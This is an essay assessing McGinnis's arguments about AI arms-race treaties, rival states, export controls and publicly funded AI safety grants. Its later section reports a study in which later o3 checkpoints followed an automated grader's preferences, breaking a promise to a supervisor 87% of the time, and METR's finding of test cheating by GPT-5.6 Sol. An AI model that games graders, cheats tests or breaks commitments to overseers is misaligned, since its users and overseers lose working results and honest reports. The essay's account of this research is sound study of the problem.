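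It is also hard to decide what the treaty should forbid. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Goertzel and Pitt's view that no clear line separates strong AI from more limited systems. Inspectors can measure compute, but compute only roughly indicates what a system can do, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI systems could serve as inspectors. These systems could see everything in a laboratory but could report only violations, so a state would not have to reveal its secrets. Both sides would first have to trust the AI inspector, which requires progress on the same safety problem that makes the treaty desirable.

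McGinnis was therefore too quick to call verification a "nonstarter". He may still be right that there will be no treaty, since states also have to want one. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement to control the AI arms race.

### Rival states

McGinnis's argument about rivals is his best one, because it does not depend on AI being cheap. He argued that if the United States holds back, worse governments gain. How much they gain depends on how far it holds back. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, and a safety test delays each release by a month. The company keeps most of its lead, particularly if it works on its next model during the test. Under a ban, it would lose the whole lead. McGinnis's argument is therefore strong against relinquishment, but he did not supply the figures it would need to count against testing.

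In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Michigan Journal of International Law, 2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states are obliged to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, on which Wilson had based his treaty. It holds that where serious and irreversible harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. They argue that this is already a general principle of international law. They combine it with the duty to protect life under human rights law, and conclude that states must act to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

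Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle has that status. Even if it does, the article answers a different question from McGinnis's. He predicted what states would do, and states often ignore their legal duties when they think their security is at stake. He could also use the principle to argue that it is reckless to let a hostile government build strong AI first. A recognized duty might still make a treaty easier to negotiate, because governments would no longer be arguing about whether to regulate, only about how.

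Lerner thought rivalry was useful in itself. In his example, ten teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. This is a good argument for having many teams look for a way to divert an asteroid, because only one has to succeed. The argument fails when the teams are building something dangerous, because one failure may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is also about 65%. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related warning from James Miller that each additional developer gives the others a reason to take more risks, since someone else may take them first.

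McGinnis assumed that the main danger was the wrong country winning the AI race. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers that consider whether the greatest risks come from the race itself. Miller had described an extreme case, in which a country losing the race launches a nuclear attack to stop its rival from finishing. A faster American program would not prevent such an attack and might provoke it.

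American policy has not been consistent about protecting the lead either. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025) criticizes the plan as a call for a global arms race, and notes that it also encourages open-source models. Rival governments can download these models as easily as anyone else, though there is a reasonable case for encouraging them, since foreign companies may come to depend on American technology.

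### Export controls in 2026

Ferguson wrote in a paper dated June 2, 2026, that neither the race between companies nor the one between the United States and China was meaningfully regulated. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

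The episode is strong evidence that a government can control advanced AI and is willing to slow one of its own leading companies. The Commerce Department did both for 19 days without a new statute. The episode is much weaker evidence that a government can control AI research. Anthropic was a known company that could switch off access to its own product, and withdrawing a finished model does not stop its maker from working on the next one. If Anthropic had already published the weights, an order to withdraw them would have achieved little.

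China proposed its own export controls on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would restrict companies from deploying listed models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

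The Chinese draft counts against a simple version of McGinnis's rivalry argument, in which America restricts its AI companies while its competitors leave theirs alone. Beijing is willing to make its companies ask permission, but the controls concern what leaves the country. A Chinese developer could comply with all of them while building the most powerful system it can at home. The exemption for published technology also fits the evidence on open weights, since requiring a license would not retrieve copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

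Neither measure shows whether compliance with a treaty could be verified, because each government acted alone, on companies within its own reach, and did not have to let foreign inspectors into a data center.

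## What public funding of AI safety research has shown

In 2023 the United States set up a grant program much like the one McGinnis had proposed in 2010, and in 2025 Britain set up a larger one. Both programs help test his idea, but neither one's published terms mention him, so they aren't evidence of his influence.

### The American grants

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), it planned to spend $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, gave $5 million toward the program. Three to ten outside experts would usually review each proposal before NSF decided whether to fund it. The private donors could observe the reviews but had no vote.

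McGinnis had wanted almost exactly this procedure, but NSF used it to fund different work. He would have funded projects that advanced AI with appropriate safeguards, whereas NSF would not fund any project that made a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply. McGinnis might have replied to Scherer that grant recipients would build safeguards into their own products, but that reply does not apply to a program that excludes companies.

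NSF got around the lack of a definition of friendly AI, which had troubled McGinnis, by making applicants write their own. Each had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the system under study, identify the conditions in which the system would stay safe, and propose a way to test this. This approach suits a system with one job, such as steering a car, but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list everything the chatbot should refuse to do. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which seems to rule out work on users who trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

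NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round to 11 projects, by ExecutiveGov's count. Some of them concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The second deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF now lists the program as archived. NSF had planned only two rounds, so the archiving does not reflect on the quality of the research. McGinnis expected a small program to grow once it had proved itself, but NSF does not appear to have published an evaluation that could show whether this one did.

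NSF had said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain why those systems were safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Meeting that standard depends largely on the developers, and the program does not require them to use the research.

### The British grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners brought the total to £27 million, and the Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted.

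UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Reviewers first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. An AISI researcher then helped each shortlisted applicant improve the plan, but was not on the panel that assessed the final version. Most grants were between £50,000 and £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time from Amazon.

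The winning projects vary widely. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying whether controlling what an AI system remembers could shape its behavior. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI also lists Bengio as one of the Project's expert advisers. The rules provide for conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that he judged LawZero's application. Still, the overlap shows a problem with expert review in a small field, where the people best able to judge the work are often doing it themselves.

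AISI does a little more than NSF to get results used. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own what they develop but must let the Project use and sublicense it free of charge. Companies can also take part, typically by receiving investment in exchange for shares, which is closer to McGinnis's idea of paying people to build safer systems. But no developer has to adopt the Project's results. Each recipient must submit a final report for AISI to review, but it is too early to evaluate the whole program.

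It is unclear whether there will be a second round. When AISI announced the 60 awards, it said applications would reopen in the summer. A later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. The institute's own funding looks more secure. DSIT, the British science and technology department, has planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

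### Germany's institute

Germany has chosen to build expertise inside the government. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, report that the National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create a body that would assess advanced models and advise ministers but have no regulatory powers. For now it is a joint effort of the federal cybersecurity office and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, and its permanent legal form is undecided. The government had not settled its finances, though outside proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. In September, Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, found that many of the questions that will determine its usefulness were still unanswered.

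This does not test McGinnis's plan directly, because it is not a grant program, but it could supply something his plan lacked. A government that employs people who can examine advanced models has a better chance of telling whether the research it funds is useful.

### The gap in spending

Scherer predicted that private investment would dwarf public grants, and he was right. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, not counting researchers' pay. That is more than 450 times NSF's first round of awards. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training a single model, Grok 4, was more than thirteen times the British program's £27 million, or about $36 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* used the same exchange rate when it put the program's initial £15 million at about $20 million.

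Companies do not publish the figures needed to compare public funding with their spending on safety alone. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total funding. This is a useful contribution to outside research, and it equals roughly 0.15% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

A program as modest as the one McGinnis proposed could pay for plenty of safety research, though it could not secure the lead he hoped friendly AI would keep. The average British grant was about £450,000, so funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost around £18 million more. Some of those may not have deserved funding, but a government could fund every promising proposal in a round like this for far less than a company spends on one leading model.

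### Choosing the right projects

Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on how well panels choose proposals at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which McGinnis took as his model. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded proposals, those with better scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' track records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

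In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process. Reviewers of the same application agreed about its quality no more than chance would predict.

These results are compatible because scores can be somewhat informative across thousands of grants but a poor guide to any one of them. This is a reason to spread money over many projects, as AISI did, instead of funding only the few that a panel ranks highest.

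Neither study involved AI safety, and citations are a weak measure of it because researchers can cite a paper hundreds of times without any developer using its method. AI also changes faster than most medicine. NSF aimed to decide within six months and allowed its larger projects to run for up to four years, so a project that began in late 2023 could still be working on its original question in 2027. AISI planned to decide about two months after the first deadline and recommended that most projects last between six months and two years. The British timetable suits this field better, although some theoretical work will need longer.

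### Safety research that adds capability

McGinnis wanted public funding for projects that advance AI and make it safer at the same time. Many safety researchers now see a problem with this approach. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, so public money spent on the same goal in the name of safety adds little and may bring dangerous systems closer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. It also made the models better behaved, and people still argue about whether it was a net gain for safety.

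In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues studied how much AI safety tests overlap with tests of general capability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely its results on various safety tests followed that score. On many of the safety tests, more capable models did better, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Other safety tests showed no such pattern.

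A safety test that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes. But the correlation suggests that the improvement would have come without a safety grant. NSF had used much the same reasoning a year earlier when it excluded projects whose safety benefits came mainly from better general performance.

The British program is less strict. One of its grants went to physicists at Stanford who are developing a more predictable method of training AI models. They will test whether it helps developers steer a model toward safer behavior, and whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. The project could be well worth funding for its safety research, but a company would pay for the work on speed and performance. Excluding all such projects would lose some good safety research. A panel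 therefore has to ask what a project would add beyond the gains developers are already pursuing, which McGinnis's selection rule did not require.

### Is indifference easy to cure?

When McGinnis called indifference fairly easy to cure, he assumed that programmers would write a machine's values into it. Developers of modern language models instead adjust billions of numbers through training until a model's outputs look right. They may publish a document describing how the model should behave, but no line of code contains its values.

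In much of this training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behavior as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two, with details in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to see whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior to match. Because a model told directly what the grader preferred might recognize the test, they instead trained it further on thousands of invented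 memos, news articles and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact.

Teaching a model only the grader's preference would prove little, because a model that learns the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and starts using them may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred double marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then subtracted the second copy's rate of double marks from the first's. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative result means that it follows the leadership's.

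They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less between versions.

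After the punctuation test, the researchers tested a more serious behavior, breaking a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty. With those preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version (40% against 24%).

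Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right party. It was less reliable for a model trained to please users. Their evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But flaws in the documents cannot easily explain the difference between early and late versions, because both learned from the same documents.

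This counts against McGinnis's claim. In one example, the late version's reasoning noted that the leadership regarded a broken promise as a serious failure, but concluded that the grader would want the task finished, and the model broke the promise. It had the information about human wishes and did not act on it. The usual remedy is more training, but that may only teach such a model what graders check for. The problem may still be solvable, and later safety training may reduce it, but solving it will take research, which makes the case for funding research stronger than McGinnis realized.

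The study also shows that grants alone are not enough for some safety research. Part of the work required unreleased versions of o3, which only OpenAI could provide, so a university would need the company's cooperation to repeat it. Outside academics could repeat the rest, which the researchers did on models that anyone can download.

### Grants and their alternatives

In 2015, Kaushal and Nolan suggested government funding, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would at least close the spending gap. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American project of that kind to build superhuman AI could provoke rivals into sabotage or escalation. Their warning applies to a race for the most powerful system. A large program that only developed and published safety methods would threaten nobody, but it would not give the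 government a leading system of its own.

Combining public research with binding rules is more promising because it answers Scherer's objection about adoption, and Germany is trying a version of this. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes its role as the central coordinator for enforcing the European Union's AI Act, while the new institute will assess models without enforcing anything. Pralle and colleagues point out that the institute depends on developers to share confidential information, and that developers may hold back if they think the Bundesnetzagentur, which currently helps run the institute, could use that information against them. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. The risk that developers will withhold information is a good reason to separate researchers from regulators while keeping both.

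McGinnis now prefers private funding. Højmark and colleagues' study supports him to some extent, since a private organization and a company produced it. But the division between public and private money is less clear than he suggests. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF program, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support Britain's Alignment Project. Who chooses the projects matters more than who pays for them. NSF kept that decision to itself, which is better for research that might embarrass a funder, whereas each funder of the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria.

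In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo questioned whether the whole subject should be a priority, arguing that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms and discourage research on them. His concern is still relevant in Germany, where, as Pralle and colleagues report, industry associations have argued that the new institute should leave labor law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to existing bodies. That division is reasonable only if those bodies have the money and expertise to do the work.

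Calo's distinction between present and speculative harms has become harder to maintain. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models. On one of its standard test setups, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. A customer who pays for working software and gets code that merely passes the tests has a problem today, and research into why models cheat also bears on whether people can keep control of more powerful ones.
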